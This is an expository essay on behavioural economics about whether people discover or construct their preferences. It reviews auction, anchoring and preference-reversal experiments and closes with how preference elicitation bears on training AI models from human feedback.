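A dealer can stop showing the endowment effect without learning how much she likes any card. She may instead have come to treat cards as stock. Dealing also doesn't make people consistent in general. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite another of List's findings, that professional sportscard dealers are prone to the "more is less" effect, in which people value a set of goods less when it includes something extra.

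### Bids that follow prices

Much of the laboratory evidence that the gap shrinks with experience comes from repeated Vickrey auctions. In the usual version, the highest bidder buys the good at the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid exactly what the good is worth to her. In the selling version, the person with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask.

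Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), offered two interpretations of the shrinking gap. Traders may be learning to act on their underlying preferences, or they may be unsure what the good is worth to them and take the last price as a cue, even though it contains no information about how much they would enjoy the good. Loomes and colleagues call the second process "shaping".

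Suppose five people would pay £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6 for a mug, and each would ask £2 more to sell it. In a buying auction, the price is the second-highest bid, £5. In a selling auction, the asks are £4, £5, £6, £7 and £8, and the price is the second-lowest, also £5. If everyone then moves halfway towards that price, the median bid rises from £4 to £4.50 and the median ask falls from £6 to £5.50. The gap between the medians shrinks from £2 to £1 even though nobody has learned anything about the mug.

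Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001), in *The Endowment Effect and Repeated Market Trials*, found that the price rule affected how bids and asks for real mugs changed over repeated auctions. When ten people took part in second-price auctions, bids rose and asks fell. Another rule set the price at the ninth-highest bid, which was below most bids, or the ninth-lowest ask, which was above most asks. Under that rule, bids fell and asks rose, so the gap between them grew. People who were discovering what a mug was worth to them should have reached the same answer under either rule.

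Loomes and colleagues report that the effect was small in List and Shogren's auctions of sandwiches with different risks of carrying pathogens, and that it disappeared when bidders had fuller information about the sandwiches. That makes sense, since a bidder who knows little about a sandwich has more reason to look at what others would pay, which teaches her about the food rather than her own taste.

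### Two bets in a repeated market

In the 2007 paper, from a research centre at the University of Nottingham, Loomes and colleagues used median-price auctions to control for shaping. In the mug example, the median price is £4 for buyers and £6 for sellers, so if everyone moves their stated value towards their own group's price, the medians stay the same.

In one experiment, 175 students at the University of East Anglia traded two bets in 33 groups of five or seven. One bet was a long shot with a 19 percent chance of £18, and the other was a safer bet with an 81 percent chance of £4. On average these pay £3.42 and £3.24. Each student took part in a buying auction and a selling auction for each bet, with six rounds per auction, and saw the market price after every round. At the end, each student chose directly between the two bets. One of each student's decisions, drawn at random, then counted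 for real.

The researchers studied the gap between asks and bids and another anomaly, preference reversal. In the usual reversal, a person chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. The opposite combination is less common. If reversals were random slips, the two should be about equally frequent.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot: average ask minus bid, all students | £1.46 | £0.53 |
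| Safer bet: average ask minus bid, all students | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Long shot: average ask minus bid, median traders | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Safer bet: average ask minus bid, median traders | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students with the usual reversal, by their asks | 49 | 42 |
| Students with the opposite reversal, by their asks | 10 | 19 |
| Students with the usual reversal, by their bids | 39 | 41 |
| Students with the opposite reversal, by their bids | 10 | 12 |

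The gap shrank for everyone, and for the median traders, whose bids and asks set the price, it was no longer statistically different from zero. Loomes and colleagues attribute this to market discipline, meaning that traders correct errors that leave them worse off. If a bet is worth £6 to a student, she bids £5 and the price is £4, she buys it anyway and has no reason to notice that her bid was too low. If the price is £5.50, she misses a bet she wanted and has a reason to bid more next time. Errors far from the price can therefore last indefinitely.

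Preference reversal barely changed. Total reversals measured by the students' asks went from 59 to 61, although they were split more evenly between the two directions, and reversals measured by bids hardly changed. Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap between asks and bids comes partly from students who treat the auction like haggling, bidding low and asking high, and who stop when they understand how it works. Someone who overprices the long shot may be making a different error, starting from the £18 prize and adjusting too little for the small chance of winning it, and she could not learn of that error from a market price.

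The students saw prices in every round, but the experimenters did not play out the bets until the end, so the students could not learn from the outcomes while they were trading. The experiment therefore tested whether people find their preferences by trading, which is a narrower question than whether they find them by consuming.

### Teaching people to be consistent

Experimenters can eliminate preference reversals more forcefully. Suppose a student prices the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3 but would rather have the safer bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for £5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for £3. She has lost £2 and has neither bet. Economists call this a money pump. In 1990, Chu and Chu made participants carry out such trades, and, as Loomes and colleagues recount, the participants quickly learned to give answers that no one could exploit.

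In a later experiment, the lesson also carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In another, experimenters only described money pumps to people, without taking any of their money, and their choices still became more consistent. Someone who becomes consistent after hearing about a money pump has learned that inconsistent answers can cost her money, not how much she would like to see a bear.

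People are seldom penalized so directly in ordinary markets, and more exposure to markets can create new inconsistencies. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments with repeated auctions. Moderate exposure eliminated the usual preference reversal, but with continued exposure people developed the opposite one. If the market was removing errors, bids should have stopped moving once they agreed with people's choices. One mechanism Braga and colleagues examined was the tendency to follow earlier prices, which gives traders no reason to stop adjusting their bids when they match their choices.

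### One real choice per person

A supporter of Plott can say that the students in these experiments needed more practice. Cubitt and colleagues saw that his hypothesis could protect expected utility theory in this way. They worked out what would distort an experiment if the hypothesis were true and how to prevent those distortions. They recommend that each subject face only one distinct choice task for real.

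A person who faces thirty gambles may still be learning at the tenth and be tired by the twentieth. She may also treat them as a portfolio and accept a risk she would refuse on its own. If she faces only one gamble, she can give it her full attention, and no other gamble affects her choice.

The experimenter can then no longer compare two choices by the same person and has to compare groups instead. To test for the Allais paradox, he could randomly assign half his subjects to choose between a sure $30 and an 80 percent chance of $40, and the other half to choose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. If people follow expected utility theory, about the same share of each group should choose the $30 prize. If 70 percent take the sure $30 but only 40 percent take the 25 percent chance of it, and the groups are large, the result is evidence against the theory, and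 nothing the subjects did earlier in the session can explain it.

The independence axiom says that a person's preference between two gambles should not change when both are diluted in the same way, as in the example. Cubitt and colleagues reviewed tests that used this design and found that the results violated the axiom in the same ways as other experiments had. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that the discovered preference hypothesis gives no good reason to doubt that these violations are real.

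A supporter of Plott could answer that someone who makes only one choice has had no practice, so her behaviour belongs to Plott's erratic first stage. The experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker supports this answer, because choices in it did move towards the theory with experience. But a supporter who relies on practice has to accept that the theory may not describe choices people make only a few times. Delaney and colleagues say learning is likely to be especially hard for choices of houses, jobs and life partners, which also matter a great deal to people.

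### Practising with dice

Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, asked whether practice changes how much risk people take, and whether the answer depends on how risk-taking is measured. They gave 97 economics students in Bari two tasks. In one, the student picked a single gamble from a menu of five or six, ranging from a sure amount to a very risky bet. In the other, the student chose between a safer and a riskier option in each of 10 or 20 pairs, with the probabilities changing from pair to pair.

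Each student had 24 practice rounds between her initial and final choices, in which she rolled a twenty-sided die and wrote down what she would have won. The researchers paid her for one of her initial or final choices, drawn at random, but not for the practice rounds. The average payment was about €5.

After the researchers excluded tasks that students had filled in incorrectly, they had 169 comparisons of a choice before practice with the same choice afterwards. Students changed their answers in 85 of these, 48 times towards more risk and 37 times towards less. In their main test, the researchers found no systematic shift in three of the four versions of the tasks, and a borderline shift towards risk in the menu of five.

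Caferra and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that students' choices changed more with the lists, especially the complex one. Two thirds of the students changed their answer on the list of 20, but a list that long leaves more room for small changes. The correlation between initial and final choices was about 0.7 for both lists, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 for the menus, so students' positions relative to one another were more stable on the lists.

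With the lists, students who made more mistakes recording their practice rolls also made more safe choices. Some of what looks like a distaste for risk may therefore be confusion about the task.

It is hard to tell whether the practice helped anyone discover a taste for risk. Caferra and colleagues acknowledge that no group repeated the task without practising, so they can't tell how many students would have changed their answers anyway. Answers didn't shift on average, but that doesn't count against discovery, because people whose expectations about their own tastes are right on average should be surprised in both directions. However, careless answers would also move in both directions. A third set of choices would help distinguish discovery from carelessness, since a student who had found her taste should repeat her second answer, while a careless one would change again.

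### Fewer mistakes, stable choices and discovered tastes

Researchers can use "learning" to mean that a person makes fewer mistakes, settles into stable choices or discovers a taste she already had, but none of these changes guarantees the others. Delaney and colleagues could measure all three in the same people because they knew what each fruit was worth to each subject.

Among the 299 subjects who played 20 rounds, 42 percent in the first round chose the basket that was best according to their current beliefs, and 69 percent did in the last round. Part of the rise occurred because subjects stopped deliberately tasting goods, but part seems to be due to fewer mistakes. Mistakes never disappeared, though. In 21 percent of choices across the whole experiment, a subject bought a good despite knowing that another one on sale was worth more.

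Their choices also became stable, and 75 percent tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Yet only 58 percent had found every fruit that was worth more to them than bread. Between 12 and 33 percent, depending on how willing to experiment one assumes they were, had tried everything they were likely to want to try and still missed at least one of the better fruits. An economist who saw only these people's purchases would see stable choices and might conclude that they knew what they liked.

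The experiments with real goods and gambles mostly concern mistakes and stability. A student who stops bidding in a Vickrey auction as if haggling makes fewer mistakes about how the auction works. Participants give more consistent answers after going through a money pump, and bidders who follow prices may settle on a stable bid, but both groups would do this whether or not they had an existing preference to discover.

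An experimenter could test whether a taste existed beforehand by checking whether people with different experiences reach the same valuation. He could randomly divide shoppers into groups, show each group different prices or give each the same cheeses in a different order, and let them eat until their valuations settled. If the groups still disagreed on average, the prices or the order had shaped what they wanted. The mug auctions were a weak version of this test. The groups still disagreed, but the bidders had experience only of prices and not of using the mugs. Even if the groups agreed, that wouldn't show the taste existed beforehand, because eating the cheese might have given all of them the same acquired taste.

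## Whether there is a true preference to discover

A shopper who settles on blue cheese after a month of tasting may have found out that she likes it. Many psychologists would say that she came to like it during that month, and that beforehand there was no fact about whether she liked it. In their view, people construct their preferences when they choose or when someone asks them, and the result depends partly on how the question is asked.

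### The case for construction

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found some of the earliest evidence against a fixed preference waiting to be discovered. In 1971 they reported that people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and in 1973 they found the same preference reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas. If a gambler were reading off a ranking already in her head, it shouldn't matter whether she was asked to choose or to name a price. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded more generally that when two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings, it is unclear which is the person's preference, or in what sense she has one.

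A defender of Plott's discovered preference hypothesis can answer that the gambler has a ranking and makes a mistake when she prices the bets. Bets are abstract, and the studies of repeated markets showed that some such mistakes fade with practice. This answer would be harder to give about a simple experience she has just had, because she has little left to find out about it.

### Prices from a social security number

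*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments that come closer to this test. They used anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one.

In the first experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, each student wrote down whether she would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. Some of the answers led to real purchases. The table shows the average maximum price for four of the products, with the students divided into fifths by their digits.

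| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits would pay more than three times as much for a keyboard as students with the lowest. Yet in every row, students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one, and over 95 percent of individual students agreed with both rankings. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the level of a person's valuations is arbitrary but the differences between them are sensible.

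A student may not know what a trackball is like to use, so the researchers switched to an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. In the second experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Each person then gave nine answers, each naming the smallest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a random price, and if it was higher than the person's own, they heard the tone and received the computer's price. People therefore did best by naming their true minimum.

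People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.8. All the groups asked for more when the tone was longer. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though everyone heard the tone repeatedly and saw the same distribution of prices from the computer.

Perhaps the students took the anchor as a hint about the going rate, or about a risk to their hearing. In the third experiment, the researchers used the first three digits of each student's social security number as the anchor, so that 678 became $6.78, and made the sounds ten times as long. Students with numbers above the median asked for an average of $5.76 to listen, and the others asked for $3.55.

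The fifth experiment is better evidence against the idea that anchors act as information. Forty-four students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, and answered a question about 10, 50 or 90 cents before pricing each one. Some saw the amounts in rising order and others in falling order. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three amounts, so the order should not have mattered if they had treated them as evidence about a fair price. But students who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45.3 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just seen 10 asked for 63.1. This is also the opposite of what we would expect if the latest amount mattered most.

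Bidding in a market didn't remove the influence of the first price either. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid to listen to a sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids converged within each group, but not between groups that had first considered $1 and groups that had first considered 10 cents. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups. This resembles the shaping that Loomes and colleagues described, because bidders followed a price that gave them no information about how much they themselves disliked the sound.

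### What the anchor left alone

At the end of the third experiment, students ranked eleven annoyances, including 300 seconds of the noise, a spoiled carton of milk and a missed bus. The noise came second on average, just behind the missed bus. Students' social security numbers affected how much payment they demanded, but not how they ranked the noise. In the fifth experiment, the order of the anchors made no significant difference to whether students would rather hear a sound again or have a finger squeezed in a vise.

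The students may have known well how bad the noise was compared with other things, and have been unsure only how to express that in dollars. Ariely and colleagues tested this by removing the money. They had 59 people at Berkeley sample the noise and a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, then asked half of them whether they would rather drink a medium glass of the mixture or hear the noise for one minute. They asked the other half the same question about three minutes of noise. Afterwards, people in the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and those in the three-minute group 162 seconds.

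The arbitrariness therefore isn't confined to money, but in this experiment too, people had to set a rate of exchange between two quantities, seconds of noise and ounces of vinegar. The evidence that people lack a settled exchange rate is much stronger than the evidence that they lack a settled view of which things are worse. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same researchers, makes the bolder claim that in some cases people don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

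### Replications

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6. This 29 percent difference was about half the original and was not statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers removed the cap that Ariely and colleagues had applied to very high answers.

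Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), three psychologists who write the blog Data Colada, objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* to calling this a failed replication. They point out that nearly half of the Bologna students' answers were 10 cents or less. Answers that low can't fall much further, and people round them, so even a large percentage effect would be hard to see. The results were too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. That criticism seems right, and Maniadis and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from their experiment alone.

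Evidence on ordinary goods is more plentiful but inconsistent. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a 2012 paper by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found only very weak effects. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three more experiments and found strong effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results. They found that the disagreement wasn't explained by whether researchers used social security numbers or random numbers, or whether they worked in classrooms or laboratories. The anchors mattered more when they spread across the range of prices that people were willing to pay, which makes sense if a price far outside a person's range doesn't help her decide what the good is worth to her.

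Effects outside the laboratory look smaller. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2025 attempt to repeat a study of what residents would pay for equipment to manage water runoff. The new estimate was 3.4 percent, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 10 percent, which ruled out an effect as large as the original.

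Other researchers' results support a real anchoring effect of uncertain and often modest size, and they are safer to rely on than Ariely's because of later findings about his other work. In September 2026, *Psychological Science* withdrew a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. The Data Colada bloggers had analysed the paper's data, and Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with or fabricated them. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. These findings don't concern the anchoring experiments, but Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the second anchoring experiment are lost, so nobody can check them.

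### Consistent choices without a prior taste

Even a modest effect is a problem for revealed preference theory, because the theory's tests would not detect it. Ariely and colleagues note that someone who remembers all her choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, no matter where her first choice came from.

Suppose a shopper has no preference among cheeses and decides by tossing a coin. A researcher asks her to choose between brie and cheddar, then cheddar and gouda, then brie and gouda. If she tosses the coin each time and forgets the results, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Two of them are cycles, such as brie over cheddar, cheddar over gouda and gouda over brie, so she has a 1 in 4 chance of contradicting herself.

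Suppose instead that she remembers her answers and tosses the coin only when they don't settle the next one. If she has picked brie over cheddar and cheddar over gouda, she picks brie over gouda without tossing. She can't produce a cycle, and she ends up with a complete ranking that she can use for the rest of her life. The order of the questions also affects which ranking she gets. Cheddar appears in both of the first two questions, so it has a one-in-two chance of ranking second, compared with one in three if all six rankings were equally likely.

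The same thing can happen with prices and budgets. In an earlier example, a shopper with the utility function (1 − a) ln b + a ln c spent the fraction a of her money on cheese. Suppose she has no idea what a should be until a shop assistant asks whether she would spend 30 percent of her money on cheese. She says yes and sticks to it. With 10 to spend, she buys 3.5 loaves and 3 cheeses when bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and 7 loaves and 1.5 cheeses when the prices are reversed. She buys more of whatever gets cheaper, and her choices satisfy GARP at any prices. An economist could estimate that a is 0.3 and predict her purchases perfectly. If the assistant had asked about 70 percent and she had agreed, the economist would have estimated 0.7 and predicted her purchases equally well.

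An economist who tested only choices between bread and cheese could miss inconsistencies in a person's preferences. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people keep their answers consistent only within a narrow area. Someone with a low social security number might ask for $3 to hear an annoying noise and $4 to put up with spoiled milk, yet rank the noise as more annoying. The economist would need both the prices and the ranking to see the contradiction. Consistent choices about one kind of good are therefore weak evidence that the preference already existed, and consistency across many kinds would be somewhat better evidence.

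### How choosing makes preferences stable

In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position that they think most researchers hold, which is that people construct their preferences when a product is new to them and develop stable ones as they gain experience. They asked which parts of experience make preferences stable: effort, making a choice, or living with the result.

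In their first study, 84 students dealt with unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, in length and in how many points a listener earned. Each student began with 20 trials of one of four kinds:

- reading descriptions of sounds;
- reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds;
- making easy choices, where one sound matched the other in loudness and length but earned fewer points;
- making hard choices, where each sound was better in some respects and worse in others.

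All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of new sounds, hearing the chosen sound each time, and finally rated every sound. The researchers counted a choice as a violation if the student later rated the chosen sound lower than the rejected one. In the group that had earlier heard sounds without choosing between them, violations fell from 35 percent in the first nine choices to 21 percent in the last nine. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices had already stabilized those students' preferences, although the planned comparisons between groups showed no significant difference in total violations.

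Confidence followed a different pattern, with students who had started with easy choices feeling surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones. They may have mistaken the ease of the task for knowledge of what they liked, so a person's feeling that she has found her taste is poor evidence that she has.

In a second study, 182 students read about pairs of products such as bicycles and microwave ovens, and half of them chose one product from each pair. All of them then estimated how important each feature would be to an average student and how far off their estimate might be. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference was only marginally significant. The participants were therefore becoming surer about an average student's weights rather than their own.

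In a third study, thirty-nine students used their own weights to make twelve choices among microwave ovens, and then rated the ovens. As they went on, they chose faster and gave narrower ranges, and violations fell from 60 percent in the first six choices to 49 percent in the last six. None of them had used the ovens, so they can't have been learning how much they enjoyed them. They might have been working out by reflection what they already cared about, or deciding what to care about.

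Part of the fall in violations may also come from how the researchers measured them. They compared every choice with ratings made at the end. Even if a student's preferences had only drifted, her last few choices would have matched those ratings better than her first few, because less time passed between those choices and the ratings. Asking for ratings again a week later would show whether her preferences had stopped changing.

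### Two shoppers with the same record

Even perfectly stable preferences would not settle whether people discover or construct them. This follows from a simple model that the mathematician George Pólya studied.

A shopper starts with no preference between brie and blue cheese. She keeps a bag with one card for each. Every evening she draws a card at random, eats that cheese, and puts the card back with another of the same kind, so each dinner makes her slightly more likely to eat that cheese again. After a thousand dinners, one more makes almost no difference, and the share of brie in her diet has settled. At the start, every share between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

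A second shopper has had a fixed taste all along. On any evening she wants brie with probability θ. She doesn't know θ, but discovers it by counting how often she wants brie. Across many shoppers like her, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The probability that the shopper with the bag eats brie, brie and then blue is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

For shoppers with a fixed taste, the probability is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over all values of θ, which is 1/3 − 1/4, also 1/12. More generally, any particular sequence in which k of n dinners are brie has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! in both models. So no record of what such shoppers choose to eat, however long it is and however many shoppers it covers, can show whether they constructed their tastes or discovered them.

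An experimenter can tell shoppers who construct their tastes from shoppers with fixed tastes by intervening. Suppose he serves everyone brie on the first three evenings. Each bag then holds four cards for brie and one for blue, so shoppers who construct their tastes will eat brie 80 percent of the time on average from then on, while shoppers with fixed tastes will still eat it 50 percent of the time. The anchoring experiments bear on the question because the researchers gave people different starting points and looked for a lasting difference.

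### Simonson's defence of inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor, had helped show that people's choices depend on which other options are available. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he nevertheless argued that researchers had taken too far the idea that people construct their preferences as they choose. People can also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things that they may not know about until they try them. A buyer who can't judge pillows might pick the medium one because it lies between soft and firm. Her choice reflects how she dealt with unfamiliar options, but she may still sleep better on a firm pillow, as she would discover after using one for a few nights.

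In one of the published replies, James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne defended the constructive view, arguing that it allows for stable preferences. On their account, a buyer who sticks to firm pillows for twenty years need not have had a disposition to like them. As the example of the two shoppers shows, stability can't settle the dispute in Simonson's favour.

Simonson's position is most plausible where something about the person can explain in advance why she would like a thing, as her neck might for the pillow. It is harder to test where her later liking is the only sign of the disposition. His side could then succeed by predicting, from something measured beforehand, who will come to like firm pillows whichever pillow they try first.

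### Why the later preference might count for more

People often assume that a preference formed after exposure has more authority than the one before it. John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. The economist John Harsanyi based welfare on the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. The argument for giving the later preference more authority, applied to the shopper and her cheese, has four premises and a conclusion.

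1. What is good for the shopper depends, at least in part, on what she prefers.
2. A preference is a poor guide when it rests on ignorance of what an option is like for her.
3. After eating the cheese, she knows better what it is like for her.
4. Her preference changed because she became less ignorant, and for no other reason.
5. So her later preference is the better guide to what is good for her.

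Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think certain things are good for people whether they want them or not, but the premise seems safe to accept for cheese. The second premise is hard to deny. Someone who wants the walnut cheese because she doesn't know walnuts make her ill has no reason to defend that preference once she finds out.

The third premise is usually true, but not always. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, a consumer who eats cheese only with chutney can still be wrong about how much she likes the cheese after a hundred meals. Experience can also remove knowledge. Someone who has drunk strong coffee for years may no longer remember what it was like to enjoy a weak cup.

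Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A smoker knows far more about smoking than she did before her first cigarette, and she now wants to smoke. Few people would conclude that her earlier wish not to start was mistaken, because smoking gave her the desire as well as the knowledge. The anchored students had also heard the noise, but what they learned about it did not explain why they differed over the price. If exposure gives people both knowledge and new desires, the later preference deserves more weight only to the extent that the change came from learning.

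There is another reason to follow the later preference, which holds even if the taste didn't exist beforehand. The shopper will eat tomorrow's cheese with the taste she has now, so her current preference is the best available forecast of what she will enjoy. That is a good reason to buy her blue cheese once she likes it, but it doesn't show that she was wrong before she liked it, or that someone should have led her to like it.

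### The inner rational agent

Economists who advise governments face a similar problem. If people take fruit when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and cake when the cake is there, their choices don't show which they want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed "libertarian paternalism", which here would mean arranging the counter so that people tend to make the choice they would want to make, while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

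In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this kind of reasoning treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the distortions and satisfy the preferences underneath. Sugden summarized the criticism to Kahneman by saying that economists simply assume that coherent latent preferences exist and then use them to judge what is good for people. A diner who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter may have no false beliefs about fruit or cake and make no error in logic. If so, correcting errors would not stop her choice from depending on how the desserts are arranged.

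Sugden sent Kahneman the paper in February 2015, expecting him to like it because Kahneman had made a similar complaint about Plott. But in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had come closer to Plott's view by saying that people normally correct inconsistent preferences when they notice them. Sugden had long suspected that this passage was a tactical concession.

Kahneman disagreed with the paper in his reply. He accepted that choices depend on context, but thought that people also have preferences about the context in which they answer. They often feel that some of their choices fit their "true self" better, such as those they make when they are calm and have time to reflect. Someone who doesn't save may feel that her true self wants to. Her own judgment about her conflicting choices justifies helping her to save, even if her other choices are inconsistent.

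People are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have lost one they already bought than if they have lost the same amount in cash. In informal trials, Kahneman and Tversky asked people about both cases in a row. People who heard about the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, but switched to buying when they heard about the lost cash. People who heard about the cash first chose to buy in both cases. Kahneman inferred that they regarded their answer about the cash as more truly theirs. If they had only wanted to agree with their first answer, the people who started with the ticket would have kept refusing.

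Kahneman also admitted that this fails in some cases. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, but people tend to prefer a sure result when the outcomes are described as lives saved and a gamble when they are described as lives lost. When he showed people that their answers conflicted, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense of which answer was their own. He said the true self has no answer in such cases.

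Sugden answered that even where the approach works, Kahneman still assumed that people have preferences that don't depend on context. By the end they agreed on how their views differed. Kahneman's latent preferences were "only less unreasonable than some alternatives" rather than fully rational, while Sugden doubted that people think much in terms of true selves or are consistent about which self is the true one.

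Kahneman's version escapes the main objection to Plott because he doesn't assume an underlying complete and coherent set of preferences, and he says where he expects to find no true preference. But as Sugden points out, it requires that a person's judgment about which context suits her not depend on when and how someone asks. Kahneman's informal trials can't establish that by themselves. If the would-be saver disowns her spending on Monday morning and her thrift on Saturday night, asking her which self is the true one doesn't settle the matter, because her answer may also depend on when she is asked.

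### The same examples in another order

The hardest case for both sides is a person who would have settled on a different taste if she had encountered the same examples in another order. The third of the six anchoring experiments contains a small version of this case, in which some students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest.

| Length of sound | Average payment asked, shortest first | Average payment asked, longest first |
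|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Ariely and colleagues explain that students were unsure how to price the first sound, then adjusted up or down from that price. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer. But at every length, the students who had started with the shortest sound asked for almost $2 more than the other group.

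Someone who believes people discover their preferences could say that three trials are too few and that the groups' prices would eventually have converged. That might be true, though the groups with different anchors in the second experiment showed no sign of converging over nine trials. Convergence would be good evidence against the view that the order had fixed what the students wanted. Even without it, a believer in discovery could still claim that people discover the part of their preferences that does not depend on the order. Going by the averages, both groups would refuse $3 for 300 seconds of noise and accept $6. At $4.50, students who started with the longest sound would accept and the others would refuse, and there seems to be no earlier fact about what either group "really" wanted.

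The agreement between the two groups is hard to explain if people construct their preferences from nothing. Students in both groups disliked the noise, disliked more of it more, and would accept a few dollars to listen to it, so these reactions must come from something about them that existed before the experiment. A person may therefore have a partial preference that rules out many choices, and fill in the rest as she goes. Kahneman's idea of a true self that has answers to some questions and not to others is similar.

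The shopper might come to prefer blue if she tastes twenty cheeses from mild to strong, but brie if she tastes them from strong to mild, and the difference might be permanent. Either way, she has eaten the same cheeses and knows the same facts about them. The informed-preference argument supports each later preference over her initial guess, but it can't rank the two against each other. If the strong cheeses merely dulled her palate, she would discover the error by tasting the mild ones again on another day. The case is harder if she has rested, tasted everything again and still prefers the same cheese.

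She could ask which taste would bring her more enjoyment, but then she would be judging her preferences by enjoyment instead of the other way round. She could also ask herself beforehand which taste she would like to have. She might have a clear answer, for example because blue cheese is expensive or because her family eats it, or she might have no answer. If she has none, a shopkeeper who chose the order of the tasting can't justify his choice by pointing out that she now likes what he sells, because she would have been just as satisfied with the other taste if he had led her to it.

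## The argument for asking people about examples

Machine-learning researchers judge models and their outputs by a metric, a rule that scores them by how good they are. For many purposes they have no formula for the metric they want, such as how good a poem is. They often show people examples instead and ask which is better. One argument for doing this draws on the idea that people discover their preferences:

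1. Nobody can write down the wanted metric.
2. People can still judge particular examples.
3. People learn what they prefer by encountering examples.
4. So researchers should show people examples and ask for their judgments.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book about training language models on people's judgments, illustrates the first two premises with two short poems about a cheerful goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no clear right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. A reader can still pick one, and her choice gives researchers an indirect metric. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar case about interpretability, meaning how easily a person can follow what a model does. Interpretability depends on the user and on what she needs the model for, so researchers may struggle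 to express it as a formula.

Della Lena and colleagues accept the third premise only if the goods people encounter vary enough. In their model, someone who always eats cheese with chutney learns little about either. The same should apply to judging examples. If every long answer from a chatbot is also neatly formatted, a reader can't easily tell whether she likes the length or the formatting. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes earlier work in which a model picked examples to determine which of two correlated features mattered for a task. The paper extends the idea to examples and questions that a model writes itself.

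Caplin and Dean support the third premise only in part, because their subjects learned what their options would pay rather than what they themselves liked. Some people nonetheless credit the premise to revealed preference theory, and to Caplin and Dean in particular.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who try to learn what people want often take rational choice theory for granted, drawing on the revealed preference tradition. But in that tradition, an observer learns a person's preferences from their choices, rather than the person learning their own preferences.

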